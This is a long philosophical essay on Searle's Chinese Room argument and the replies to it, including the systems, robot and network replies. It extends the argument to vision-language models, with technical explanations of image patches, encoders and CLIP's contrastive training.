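A critic in the 1860s could have supported the third line with a thought experiment. A man in a dark room pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, he is making electromagnetic waves, so there should be light, but the room is pitch-black. Maxwell could have correctly answered that the waves are there but are far too long and weak for human eyes to see, and his audience would probably have laughed. Only further research could show the critic was wrong. The Churchlands think that Searle, like the critic, has mistaken what people can imagine for what is possible.

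Searle replied that light and computation are not alike. Physicists explain light by what electromagnetic waves cause, but 0s and 1s, considered only as symbols, cause nothing beyond the next step of the program. If the Churchlands mean the abstract program, it has no physical powers that could produce meaning. If they mean the physical machine that runs it, they have given up strong AI, which holds that the material makes no difference.

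Even if a program is purely formal, running it might produce understanding. A running program makes a machine's physical states cause one another in a particular pattern, and many materials can have the same pattern. Chalmers parodied Searle's reasoning by arguing that recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The recipe itself is not crumbly, but carrying it out produces something that is. Searle could reply that a cake also needs flour, and that the brain's chemistry plays the same role in understanding. He may be right, but he would need evidence about brains to show it, as the Churchlands argue.

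Paul and Patricia Churchland asked which of the brain's causal powers an artificial mind would need. Presumably it would not need the power to smell bad when rotting, just as an aircraft does not need to lay eggs like a bird. They think only research can identify the powers that matter, and they doubt that these include the brain's particular chemistry.

### Speed and the "intuition pump"

The man with the magnet fails to light up the room because he moves it too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 1997 that the Chinese Room misleads people in the same way, because Searle has slowed down a normally fast process so far that nobody recognises it as understanding. A small language model today may have seven billion connection strengths and use almost all of them to produce each word or part of a word. An operator who did one multiplication a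 second, without sleeping, would need more than two hundred years to produce each word or part of a word.

In 1987 Dennett argued that speed is part of intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond is not intelligent in practice. So a fast computer might be intelligent even though the man in the room, running the same program, is not. Pinker claims only that the man's slowness makes people's intuitions about the room unreliable.

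Maudlin disagreed with Dennett in 1989 because he could find no necessary condition for thought or consciousness that an extremely slow system violates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Searle was writing about understanding, not speed of thought. If people met aliens who thought a thousand times faster, they would not conclude that they themselves had never understood their own language. Maudlin's answer seems right, and it defeats Dennett's claim if that claim is meant to cover understanding. It does not refute Pinker's claim, because a slow system could understand even if nobody who watched it would think so.

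In his 1980 commentary, *The milk of human intentionality*, Dennett called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump", a term that came out of his discussions with Hofstadter. He meant that it reaches its conclusion by prompting a strong reaction to a story, and in 2013 he was still calling it fallacious and misleading. Searle's critics use intuition pumps too, including the thought experiments about the luminous room and the replaced neurons. A fair way to test each one is to change details that are not supposed to matter and see whether the reaction persists.

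### The case for networks, and the Chinese gym

The Churchlands had their own reasons for doubting that programs like Schank's would ever think. By the late 1970s such programs were struggling with tasks that brains do easily, such as recognising objects. Signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, yet computers took far longer to do these tasks. The Churchlands concluded that computers were organised in the wrong way.

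They described a simple network with three layers of units. An input, such as an image, sets each unit in the first layer to a level of activity. Each of these units sends a signal to every unit in the next layer, and the strength of the connection determines how much the signal counts. Each unit in the middle layer adds up the signals it receives and passes the result on in the same way. The network therefore turns one list of numbers into another. Nobody has to write down, or even know, how it should do this. A trainer supplies examples of inputs with the right outputs, and a procedure adjusts the connections until the network reproduces those outputs.

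A neural network does its calculations in parallel, keeps working if it loses some connections, and stores what it has learned across all of them. According to Churchland and Churchland, it does not handle symbols by rules unless it learns to, so Searle's argument would not apply to it even if the argument were sound. Andy Clark took a similar view in 1991. He agreed with Searle about Schank's programs but thought a functional account of the mind could still be right if it described the mind in fine enough detail, at about the level of a neural network. Dennett later wrote in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the old rule-based AI was dead but strong AI was not, and he counted computational neuroscience as a form of strong AI.

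Searle replied that a serial machine, which works step by step, can do any computation a parallel machine can. In 1990 most neural networks were programs running on ordinary computers. He argued that if a man working alone can do the same computation without understanding Chinese, the parallel machine does not understand Chinese just by doing that computation.

Searle also offered a new thought experiment for anyone who thought the parallel arrangement was important. The Chinese gym is a hall full of men who speak only English. Each does the job of a unit or a connection in the network, and together they produce correct answers to questions in Chinese. Searle saw no way for the group as a whole to learn what the words mean.

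Earlier writers had also imagined crowds of people carrying out a computation. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to one another, and learn the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. In 1978 Block imagined the population of China telephoning one another in the pattern in which neurons fire. Cole reversed the idea in 1984 by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious. The neurons would mistakenly find it incredible that together they produced someone who understood English.

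The Churchlands noticed that the gym has the same weakness as the water pipes. It does not matter that no one in the hall understands Chinese, because no neuron understands English either. They also objected that the hall is far too small. A brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with more than 10<sup>3</sup> connections each, so a faithful copy would need at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. If that many people were assembled correctly, the Churchlands would expect the result to think, though slowly. Searle allowed that a big enough gym might have mental features that its members lack, but said that this would have nothing to do with computation.

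The Churchlands were wrong to think that neural networks escape Searle's argument, since a man with enough paper could do a network's additions and multiplications one at a time. But in extending the argument to networks, Searle again assumes that if the man does not understand, neither does anything his work produces. Replacing the rulebook with a network does not make that assumption any stronger or weaker.

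### A program that nobody wrote

In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (2026), Chang-Eop Kim argues that networks matter for a different reason. Kim distinguishes thought experiments that depend on the structure of a situation from ones that depend on an image of how something works. For example, a person deciding whether to let a trolley kill one person or five faces the same dilemma if the trolley is a self-driving car. Kim thinks the Chinese Room depends much more on its image, a man turning the pages of a rulebook, and that this image was accurate for the AI of 1980 but isn't now.

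Kim finds two assumptions in the Chinese Room image. The first is that somebody wrote the rules in advance and that the symbols have no relations except those the rules state, so that "mountain" and "river" are as unconnected as any two marks. The second is that the system has no access to its own processing. Against the first, Kim cites a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using a method nobody had programmed, based on the Fourier transform. Another network, trained only on lists of legal moves in the game Othello, developed an internal map of the board. Kim also relies on similarities between language and vision models.

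The evidence against the second assumption is weaker. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted the internal pattern for a concept such as "ships" into language models and asked whether they noticed anything. The best model identified the concept only about 20 percent of the time. Another group tested 21 open models for special knowledge of their own workings and found none.

Kim does not claim that any of this proves understanding, and concedes that the formal argument may survive. The argument does survive, because Searle never needed the rules to be hand-written. In 1980 Searle wrote that whatever formal principles a computer follows, a person could follow them without understanding anything. In a trained network, the principles are instructions to multiply certain numbers and add the results. The operator can carry them out whether a programmer or a training procedure chose the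 numbers. He could even do the training, which is also a program. It compares the network's answers with the right ones and adjusts the numbers.

The evidence about self-reports does not change the position of the man in the room either. If somebody altered the figures on his scratch paper to insert the concept of ships, he might hand out Chinese characters that mean "I am thinking about ships" without knowing it. Kim suggests that people would be less sure the person in the room understands nothing if he began reporting correctly what he was processing, but the report would come from the program in Chinese, not from him.

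The claim that a person can carry out any program has limits. Nobody would live long enough to run a large model by hand, and the philosopher Mark Sprevak has questioned the assumption that any system can run any program. The claim also covers only programs. In the 1980s the engineer Carver Mead built chips that respond to light with circuits modelled on a cat's retina. A person could calculate what such a chip would do, but would not be responding to light. These limits give no reason to think that an ordinary network on a digital computer escapes Searle's argument, because a person working through its calculations would understand no more Chinese than Searle did.

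Kim is right that much of the room's persuasive force comes from picturing a list of rules for matching shapes, which seems to contain too little for anything in the room to understand. Searle's description does not justify that picture, since a rulebook good enough to pass for a native speaker might have as much internal structure as any network. Critics such as Copeland could agree with Searle about Schank's programs by looking at how little those programs contained, but they would have to find out what a trained network has learned before agreeing with him about it.

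## Would a camera and a body give the room understanding?

The operator in the Chinese Room does not know the Chinese word for "hamburger", and he could not learn it from anything in the room. People outside the room learn what hamburgers are by seeing, making or tasting them, or by hearing others talk about them. Some researchers at Yale, where Schank worked, told Searle that the computer lacked these ways of learning, and proposed putting it inside a robot. Searle called their proposal the robot reply.

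As Searle describes it, the robot's program not only exchanges symbols but also makes the robot do something very much like perceiving, walking, hammering nails, eating and drinking. A television camera enables the robot to "see", and arms and legs enable it to "act". Supporters of the reply grant Searle that a computer shut in a room does not know what words mean, but they say that this robot, unlike Schank's computer, would really understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boden, Dennett, Fodor, Harnad and the roboticist Hans Moravec have all endorsed some version of the reply at some time.

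### The television camera

Searle's 1980 paper therefore already covers a computer that takes in images. To answer the robot reply, Searle puts the operator inside the robot, with more Chinese symbols and more rules in English for matching them. Without the operator knowing it, some of the symbols he receives come from the television camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors in the robot's arms and legs. Searle compares him to the homunculus, the little man inside the head who, in some theories of vision, looks at what the eyes deliver, except that the operator doesn't know what is going on. Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

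In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, the camera's output reaches the room as a stream of binary digits on a ticker tape. The instruction books explain how to combine the digits with the Chinese characters. The operator has more work to do, but he still cannot tell what any of the characters mean.

Before giving this answer, Searle pointed out that people who make the robot reply concede a point against strong AI. By saying that the right program also needs a camera and legs, they add causal relations with the outside world, and so admit that thinking is not solely a matter of handling symbols.

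Searle is right that running the same program as a brain is not in itself enough for having beliefs, and some of his critics agree, including Fodor, who accepted the point in 1980. But these critics can still claim that a program with the right connections to the world would understand. That claim is more relevant to a vision-language model, because the model receives images. Searle's only objection to it is that a camera just gives the person in the room more symbols.

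This objection also relies on the operator's ignorance, so supporters of the systems reply can give the same answer as before. Boden argued in 1988 that people, not brains, see bean sprouts and understand English. The operator takes the place of the robot's brain, so on her view, whether he understands is the wrong question. The Stanford Encyclopedia imagines somebody asking the robot in Chinese what it sees and getting the answer "My old friend Shakey". If somebody telephoned Searle, the operator, and asked him the same question in English, he might complain about seeing the same four walls. He also would not be guilty of homicide if the robot went on a rampage through Tokyo while he was working through his notebooks.

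Like Cole's program that answers in Chinese and Korean, the example shows only that the operator does not see Shakey. It leaves open whether anyone else does, though Searle denies it.

### The wrong link

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy links the robot reply to causal theories of meaning. Around 1980 many philosophers were coming to think that words and thoughts are about things partly because of causal connections with those things. In 1981 Hilary Putnam imagined a brain in a vat whose nerves connect only to a computer that generates an imaginary world. The brain might use the word "vat", but the word would not refer to vats, because the brain's use of it has no relevant causal connection to them. If these theories are right, a symbol inside the robot could be about hamburgers because hamburgers regularly cause it, even if nobody inside the robot knows this. Searle resisted these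 theories and continued to treat meaning as subjective and dependent on consciousness.

Fodor used the same idea in his 1980 commentary. He argued that a computer might have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to it, and that connections that run through a man in the robot's head are not the right ones. He admitted that nobody knows which connections are right. He thought Searle had found one connection that fails and wrongly inferred that all of them would.

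Fodor is right that the inference is bad, but it is not obvious that the man is a bad link. He passes symbols on exactly as a computer would. If someone replaces the hamburger in front of the camera with a shoe, he receives and sends out different symbols. A telegraph clerk can relay a message in a language he cannot read without changing what it is about. If regular causal connections give symbols their meaning, the robot's symbols might well be about hamburgers even with the man in its head. His ignorance would then be irrelevant, and Fodor would not need to call him the wrong link.

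By 1991 Fodor had substantially changed his objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he now argued that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next step, with no person intervening. In the room, a symbol makes the man look up a rule, and the man then acts on it. By this definition he is not running the program that a Chinese speaker's brain runs, so we can't conclude anything from his failure to understand about the brain or about a computer that does run that program.

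Searle called Fodor's criticism "perhaps the most desperate" he had met. He complained that Fodor gave no argument for claiming that the man fails to carry out the program's steps precisely because he sets out to do so. Searle has the stronger case. Fodor's definition, like the one Hayes used against Harnad, implies that nobody ever runs a program by hand. A computer also has many electrical events between one symbol and the next, so Fodor would have to explain why a person's decisions are a different kind of intermediary.

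### Harnad's argument about sensors

Harnad defended Searle against the systems reply and the virtual mind reply, but he thinks the Chinese Room argument fails against robots because of what their sensors do. In *Minds, Machines and Searle* (1989), he calls sensors transducers, devices that turn one kind of physical signal into another. A retina and a camera's sensor, for example, both turn light into electrical signals.

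He explains the point with a thermostat. A program can simulate one by taking in a number that stands for the temperature, comparing it with a set value and printing 1 for furnace on or 0 for off. A real thermostat needs a thermometer that responds to heat and a furnace that produces it. A computer could do the comparison, but it could not replace the thermometer or the furnace. In the same way, a program can calculate what light would do to a sensor, but it starts from numbers, not light.

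To use the Chinese Room argument against a robot that sees, Searle has to do everything the robot does. Otherwise supporters of the systems reply can say that the seeing depends on whatever he left out. He also has to do it all without seeing the objects in front of the robot. Harnad argues that he cannot meet both conditions, because he has only two options:

1. He handles the symbols between the camera and the motors. Then he is not doing all of the robot's work, and it is no surprise that he does not see what the robot is looking at.
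2. He replaces the camera as well, by looking at the scene or at a screen. Then he does see it.

Harnad concludes that the argument does not work against a robot's perception, and he made the same claim about a wider test in *A Machine Incarnation of an Old Philosophical Problem* (1991).

Harnad says that Searle cannot describe a case in which the operator replaces the camera, does all the calculations and still does not learn what he is looking at. A defender of Searle could offer one. Suppose that the operator looks through a narrow tube at one tiny point of the scene at a time, in an order that makes no sense to him. He writes down a number for the brightness of each point and then applies the rules to the numbers. He sees patches of light and dark, but he could finish the job without learning that there was a hamburger in front of him. If this case works, a sensor does not by itself protect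 the robot from the argument, and the robot's supporters have to fall back on saying that the operator is only part of the system.

A possible answer from Harnad is that brains seem to contain several internal maps that preserve the layout of the sensory surface, so it may be impossible to say where sensing stops and computing starts. If so, nobody could do the job of an eye and brain by writing down brightness values and calculating with them. But an ordinary digital camera does have such a boundary, because everything after its sensor produces the numbers is computation.

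If Harnad's argument succeeds, it shows only that the operator's ignorance is no evidence that the robot sees nothing. Searle could accept this, since a camera is not a program.

Harnad proposes a Total Turing Test, which a candidate passes if nobody can distinguish it from a person in anything it does, including writing, seeing and moving. He thinks people would then have as much reason to believe it has a mind as they have to believe that other people do. In a later reply to a critic, he admitted that passing doesn't guarantee a mind, since even a candidate that matched a person down to the neurons and molecules might not have one.

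Harnad also suspected in 1989 that a system might need senses and a body to pass even Turing's original test, which uses only writing, because people's ability to use language may not be separable from everything else they can do. Language models trained only on text have since become fluent in conversation on almost any subject, which counts heavily against this conjecture. Harnad wrote that if a program running on a VAX, a common computer of the time, could pass the written test, he would be almost evenly divided between trusting the test and doubting the computer. He might then reject the written test in favour of the robotic one.

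### Stored image files

A robot turns light into signals itself, whereas a vision-language model usually receives an image file that a separate camera has already produced. Every step from the numbers in that file to the finished description is a computation. The operator can therefore do all of the model's work without seeing the image, and Harnad's argument does not protect the model. Harnad concedes that if all of a mechanism's inputs and outputs were symbols, everything in between could be symbolic too, and Searle's scepticism "might be justified".

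Some of his other remarks are more favourable to image files. He distinguishes codes that depend on convention from codes in which physics fixes the relation between a token and what it stands for. The word "hamburger" could have meant anything, but the light reflected from a hamburger determined the numbers in a photograph of it. By this standard, a photograph has a closer connection to its subject than a word does. But that connection lies in the photograph's history, and the model processes only the numbers. If an artist or another program happened to produce an identical file without a hamburger, the model would do the same thing.

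In a footnote, Harnad says that a program may be purely symbolic when it depends on people to interpret it, but not when it is permanently wired to sensors and motors that fix what its states are about. Whether an image model is purely symbolic therefore depends on what one counts as part of the system. A model that receives files is purely symbolic on its own, but a larger system that includes the cameras and the people who use them may not be. That larger system contains photographers who know what their pictures show, so understanding somewhere in the system is not evidence that the model understands the pictures.

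### Learning by acting

The philosopher Tim Crane puts more weight on action. In *The Mechanical Mind* (1995), he argues that if the operator who has memorised all the rules and data also started acting in the world of Chinese people, the man would probably soon realise what the symbols meant. Crane agrees with Searle that neither the man in the room nor the room alone understands Chinese, but thinks that if the outside world had some effect on the room, meaning "might begin to get a foothold". As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, he accepts that this makes thinking more than handling symbols.

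Crane is surely right that a man living among Chinese speakers would learn some Chinese. If people handed him hamburgers often enough, he would notice which characters went with them and work out the word. But he could do this because he could see the hamburgers himself. The operator inside the robot has only the symbols from the camera, with no other view of the hamburger to compare them to. So Crane's example doesn't show that a program would come to understand Chinese if engineers connected it to a camera.

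Acting adds feedback that a camera alone does not provide. When a robot reaches for an object, what its camera records next depends partly on that movement, and its program can use the result to correct its next attempt. The operator might notice that certain symbols come back whenever he hands out certain others, but he would not know that this pattern had anything to do with an arm.

Boden thinks Searle is wrong to treat a program as pure syntax, because running it makes a machine do things. She says this gives the program "a toehold in semantics", and that a robot's program might have the causal powers it needs to refer to a hamburger. Researchers in developmental robotics have tried to build on the idea that learning connects words with things. They show a robot an object from several angles while telling it the object's name.

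Senses other than vision may also be able to make this connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions that Rapaport compared the Chinese Room with Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child and learned language from words her teacher spelled into her hand. Her case shows that a person can learn what words mean without seeing or hearing, but not that a person could do so without any senses, since she could touch the things her teacher was naming.

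### Perception before concepts

Any account on which the senses supply meaning has to explain how they get started. Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, accepts Searle's answer to the robot reply. To the man in the room, Müller agrees, input from a camera is "just more Chinese". But babies open their eyes and learn to see, and the signals from their eyes do not come with labels either. So Müller asks what has to be innate for this to be possible. He suggests three things:

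1. a will to learn and to refer to an outside world;
2. an awareness of which signals come from which sense organ;
3. some structure in the signals that makes it possible to pick out an object and recognise it again as the same one.

Müller argues only that structure is needed. Astronomers who received a radio signal from another planet might find a pattern in it and still be unable to decode it. To decode a television signal by hand, a person would have to want to do so, know that the signal is a sequence of images, and know something about what images are like. Müller concludes that vision must begin with something already spatial, in which edges and areas appear as themselves and not as a code. He compares it to a badly tuned black-and-white television on which a viewer can just make something out.

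The content of this early stage is nonconceptual, meaning that it represents the world as being a certain way without the perceiver needing concepts for what is there. A baby can see one thing move past another without having the concept of a dog or a ball. Müller argues for this partly from illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion (named after a different Müller), two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who knows they are equal. He infers that beliefs and learned concepts do not affect this stage of vision. A drawing that looks like a duck and then like a rabbit is different, because seeing it both ways requires having learned about ducks and rabbits.

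If Müller is right, people who describe a picture of a dog rely on an ability to see shapes that they had before they learned any words. A model that produced the same description might lack that ability.

However, Müller's account does not answer Searle's objection to robots. Müller allows that the early stage may follow an algorithm. If it does, the operator could carry it out, using rules that find edges and join neighbouring ones, but he would see only symbols. Something can be spatial for the whole system without being spatial for the man doing its calculations. Müller does not claim his account is complete, and he leaves open how any of this becomes conscious experience.

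### The combination reply and the "mechanical dummy"

Some of Searle's critics in Berkeley and at Stanford suggested combining the systems, robot and brain simulator replies. They imagined a robot that behaves exactly like a person and has a brain-shaped computer in its head, running a program that copies all the synapses of a human brain. They argued that if we think of the robot as a single system and not as a computer with inputs and outputs, everyone would have to credit it with intentionality. The philosopher Georges Rey, who combined the systems and robot replies in 1986, also thought it reasonable to credit such a system with intentionality.

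Searle agrees that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to believe that the robot had intentional states, as long as people knew nothing more about it. But he says the brain-shaped computer and its program contribute nothing to this belief, which would come from the robot looking and behaving like a human being. People would naturally assume that something inside it resembled what is inside them.

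Searle then supposes that people discover a man inside the robot. The man follows a set of rules, taking in meaningless symbols from the robot's sensors and sending others to its motors. He does not see what comes into the robot's eyes, does not intend to move its arm, and understands nothing that anyone says to it. Searle thinks that people would now regard the robot as an "ingenious mechanical dummy" and stop believing that it had a mind, because they would no longer need a mind to explain what it did. But people credit dogs and apes with minds, he says, partly because the animals' behaviour makes no sense otherwise, and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin made of much the same stuff as ours.

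A weakness of this answer is that explaining the robot's behaviour in terms of its program does not show that it lacks a mind, unless Searle has already established that programs cannot produce minds. Neuroscientists may one day explain everything a person does by describing how neurons make one another fire, without mentioning beliefs or intentions, and nobody would conclude that people have no minds. Searle could reply that people share the robot's behaviour but not its materials, and that everyone knows from their own case that human brains produce thoughts. That is a reason to be more confident that other people have minds than that the robot does, but it does not justify concluding that the robot has no mind.

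### What a vision-language model has in common with the robot

A vision-language model takes in images, much as the robot does through its television camera, but it usually has no body and no position in the world from which it sees things. Without a body, it cannot walk round a hamburger, pick it up or find out whether it is plastic. The pictures it receives show what other people chose to photograph, from where they stood. Some chat assistants also accept live video from a phone, but the person holding the phone decides where to point it.

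This matters most to people who accept some version of the robot reply. By Crane's standard, a model that only describes photographs interacts too little with the world its words are about. By Harnad's, it falls far short because it can't do most of what a person can, however accurate its descriptions are. Searle's objection doesn't depend on any of this, because he thought even the complete robot would understand nothing.

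Models that control robots supply some of what is missing. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented RT-2, a vision-language model further trained on recordings of a robot arm at work. RT-2 takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs a short string of numbers that specifies how the arm should move and how far the gripper should open. Google's Gemini Robotics models, which first appeared in 2025, also add movement to a vision-language model's outputs. Such a model can receive images from a camera on the robot it controls, and its actions affect what the camera shows next.

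These robots can do far less than the one in the robot reply, which could pass for a person in the combined version. Most of what RT-2 learned about objects also came from pictures and text on the web, not from handling them. But anyone who thinks understanding requires acting in the world has more reason to attribute understanding to these robots than to a model that only writes captions.

Searle's thought experiment applies to RT-2 almost exactly as he wrote it. The operator would receive numbers from a camera, follow the rules and hand out other numbers that make a gripper close around a hamburger. He would not know that there was a camera, a gripper or a hamburger.

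## What does the person in the room receive when the input is a picture?

A digital photograph is a grid of coloured dots called pixels, each stored as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light. A vision-language model does arithmetic on these numbers until it produces a sentence. If the operator in the Chinese Room did the model's work by hand, he would receive a very long list of numbers and would never see the photograph. This matters to Searle's argument because if he saw a photograph of a dog, he could tell that it showed a dog.

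### From pixels to patches

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, describes an image as a block of numbers with a height, a width and a number of colour channels. A colour image 224 pixels high and 224 wide has 50,176 pixels and three colour channels, so it contains 150,528 numbers. Each is normally a whole number from 0 to 255. One pixel of a brown dog's fur might be 139, 94, 60.

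To work out what is in the image, the program has to relate the image's parts to one another. Comparing every pixel with every other would take about 2.5 billion comparisons. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* by cutting the image into small squares, called patches, and handling the patches as a language model handles words. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, the 224-pixel image divides into 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches. Each patch has 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, which the program writes out in a single line.

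The program then converts each line of 588 numbers into a list of 1,024. To get the first number of the new list, it multiplies each of the 588 by a weight, a number fixed during training, and adds up the results. It does the same with a different set of weights for each of the other 1,023. That takes 588 × 1,024 = 602,112 multiplications for one patch, and about 154 million for the whole image. The program uses the same weights for every patch.

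So far, a patch's list doesn't indicate where in the image the patch came from. The program therefore adds another list of 1,024 numbers, different for each of the 256 positions. Training sets these numbers too.

### From patches to words

The 256 lists next go through an image encoder, a neural network that in this example has 24 layers. Each layer starts with an operation called attention, which compares each patch's list with all the others, uses the comparisons to weight them, and adds the weighted mixture to the patch's own list. The layer then puts each list separately through a small network like the one the Churchlands described. By the end, the list for a patch of brown fur also depends on the rest of the image, including the ear or collar a few patches away.

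A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and has a list of numbers for each. The encoder's lists may differ in length from these, so the language model can't use them directly. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced a model called LLaVA, added a table of weights to convert them. Multiplying an encoder list by this table gives an image token, which is a list of the same length as the language model's lists for words. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a version of LLaVA that receives a single sequence of 576 image tokens followed by the tokens of the user's question.

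Some models reduce the number of image tokens. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 cuts an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and averages them in blocks of 16, which leaves 256 image tokens.

From the combined sequence, the language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. There are about 262,000 of these in the models that Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and calculates again. If v stands for the image tokens and t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub> and so on for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is:

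P(t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>n</sub> | v) = P(t<sub>1</sub> | v) × P(t<sub>2</sub> | v, t<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(t<sub>n</sub> | v, t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>n−1</sub>)

Given a photograph of a brown dog on a beach, the program might start its answer with "A brown". It might then give "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "horse" 0.02, and pick "dog". It continues this way until it picks a marker that ends the answer.

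### Models without a separate encoder

Most vision-language models still use an image encoder trained beforehand, but some recent ones do without it. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 cuts the image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and turns each directly into an image token with a single table of weights, plus numbers for its row and column. According to Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, the language model itself takes over the visual processing. In *From Pixels to Words*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe their model NEO-ov, which makes one token from each region of 32 by 32 pixels. They argue that encoders trained to match images with text keep the general meaning of a picture but lose texture and fine spatial detail.

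Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained models of 11 sizes with and without an encoder. The models without one needed more computation to do equally well on images, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Extrapolating, the researchers expect it to close at about a thousandth of the computation used to train a leading model, though much later for describing photographs than for answering science questions with simple diagrams. They also found that, in the models without an encoder, the early layers of the language model did the encoder's job.

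The operator does much the same work in both designs, multiplying and adding. But the newer design has no separate part that could see the picture, which is a problem for anyone who wants to say that the encoder does the seeing and the language model only talks about the picture.

### Learning which caption goes with which picture

LLaVA's image encoder came from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) first tried to train a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was inefficient. They got better results by training it on an easier task, matching each image in a batch to its caption.

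An image encoder turns each image into one list of numbers, and a second network does the same for each caption. The program scales the lists to a standard length, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is their similarity, a number from −1 to 1. If s(i, j) is the similarity of image i and caption j, and there are N matching pairs in the batch, the program calculates:

L<sub>image</sub> = −(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> ln [ e<sup>s(i,i)/τ</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>s(i,j)/τ</sup> ]

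L<sub>text</sub> = −(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> ln [ e<sup>s(i,i)/τ</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>s(j,i)/τ</sup> ]

L = (L<sub>image</sub> + L<sub>text</sub>) / 2

The fraction in the top line is the probability that the program gives to the right caption for image i. The penalty for that image is zero if the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The middle line does the same in the other direction, from captions to images. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. In CLIP it started at 0.07, and training adjusted it. This training is called contrastive because the program learns by contrasting right pairings with wrong ones.

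Suppose that a batch has only two images and two captions, with these similarities:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a hamburger on a plate" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the dog | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Photograph of the hamburger | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Dividing the four similarities by a temperature of 0.1 gives 3, 1, 2 and 4. The probability of the right caption is e<sup>3</sup> / (e<sup>3</sup> + e<sup>1</sup>), or 0.88, for the dog photograph and also 0.88 for the hamburger photograph. The probability of the right photograph is 0.73 for the dog caption and 0.95 for the hamburger caption. The average penalty is L = 0.154. If all four similarities had been equal, which is equivalent to guessing, L would have been 0.693.

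The training procedure now changes the weights of both networks slightly to reduce L. The biggest problem in the table is the 0.2, which means the hamburger photograph is too similar to the dog caption. If the changes bring that number down to 0 and leave the others unchanged, L falls to 0.061.

CLIP trained on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The only outside information the program receives is which text came with which image, without any definition of a dog.

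An encoder trained in this way tends to group pictures by how people would describe them. When Radford and colleagues used such an encoder's similarity scores to look for duplicate images, different footballs scored as almost identical, as did different flowers of the same species. But two copies of one picture of fur or stripes, resized by different methods, could score as surprisingly dissimilar.

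A vision-language model then needs further training to predict the right next word. In a model without an encoder, this may be the only training that connects images with text. Chen and colleagues point out that such a model is trained only to predict words, so it learns about images only what helps with that prediction. In their experiments, these models improved slowly at first and then suddenly. The researchers suspect that the image tokens were initially useless, and that the model didn't use them until they began to help.

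### The operator's arithmetic

Suppose the operator has to describe the photograph of the dog. He receives 150,528 numerals on paper and rulebooks full of weights. If he does one multiplication a second without stopping, converting the first patch takes him a week, and converting all 256 takes nearly five years. Working through the encoder would then take him about 2,500 years, because an encoder of this size has about 300 million weights and uses nearly all of them for every patch. After that, he has to do the language model's calculations for each word. Finally, he looks up the number of the chosen token in a table and hands out the Chinese characters next to it. They mean "a brown dog is lying on a beach," but he doesn't know that there was a picture, a dog or a beach.

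Unlike Searle's original operator, the person in this room understands some of what he handles. He can read the numerals and knows that 139 is more than 94, but not that they measure red and green light. Müller notes in a footnote that a computer understands less than Searle's man, who understands his English instructions, while the computer only carries out operations on its memory. If that is right, the example overstates what the computer understands.

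People did similar work during the Second World War, when Turing wrote programs in English for the human "computers" who worked on German codes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these workers did not need to know what the programs were doing.

### The narrow argument for pictures

Searle's narrow argument transfers to pictures with few changes. If D is a program for describing pictures, it runs:

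1. If strong AI is true, there is a program, D, such that anyone or anything that runs D on a picture comes to understand what the picture shows by running it.
2. I could run D on a picture and still not understand what it shows.
3. So strong AI is false.

The opening premise is now about understanding what one photograph shows, whereas understanding Chinese is a lasting ability. It also leaves out anyone who believes that a vision-language model understands pictures because it learned from real photographs of real dogs, and not just because it runs D, so the argument does not refute that view.

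Searle supported his premise that the operator understands no Chinese by comparing the Chinese stories with English ones. In the image version, the people outside sometimes show the operator a photograph and ask him to describe it, and sometimes give him only the numbers that encode one. His descriptions are equally good in both cases, but he knows what is in the photographs and doesn't know what the numbers represent.

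The program must also produce its descriptions in Chinese. If they were in English, the operator would read "a brown dog lying on a beach" and know what the picture showed. He would have learned this from reading the output, not from running the program, but the example would no longer be a clear case of someone who does not understand.

If the operator receives numbers and returns Chinese, the premise that the operator lacks understanding seems as secure as it was in 1980. The conclusion is also open to the same objection, that something other than the operator might understand the picture.

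### An operator who can see

The operator in Searle's room sees the same characters a Chinese reader would see, but he can't read Chinese. If somebody passes him a photograph of a dog, though, he will recognise the dog before he opens the rulebook, and the premise that he could run the program without understanding the picture will be false. The parallel with the Chinese Room therefore holds only if he receives the picture as numbers.

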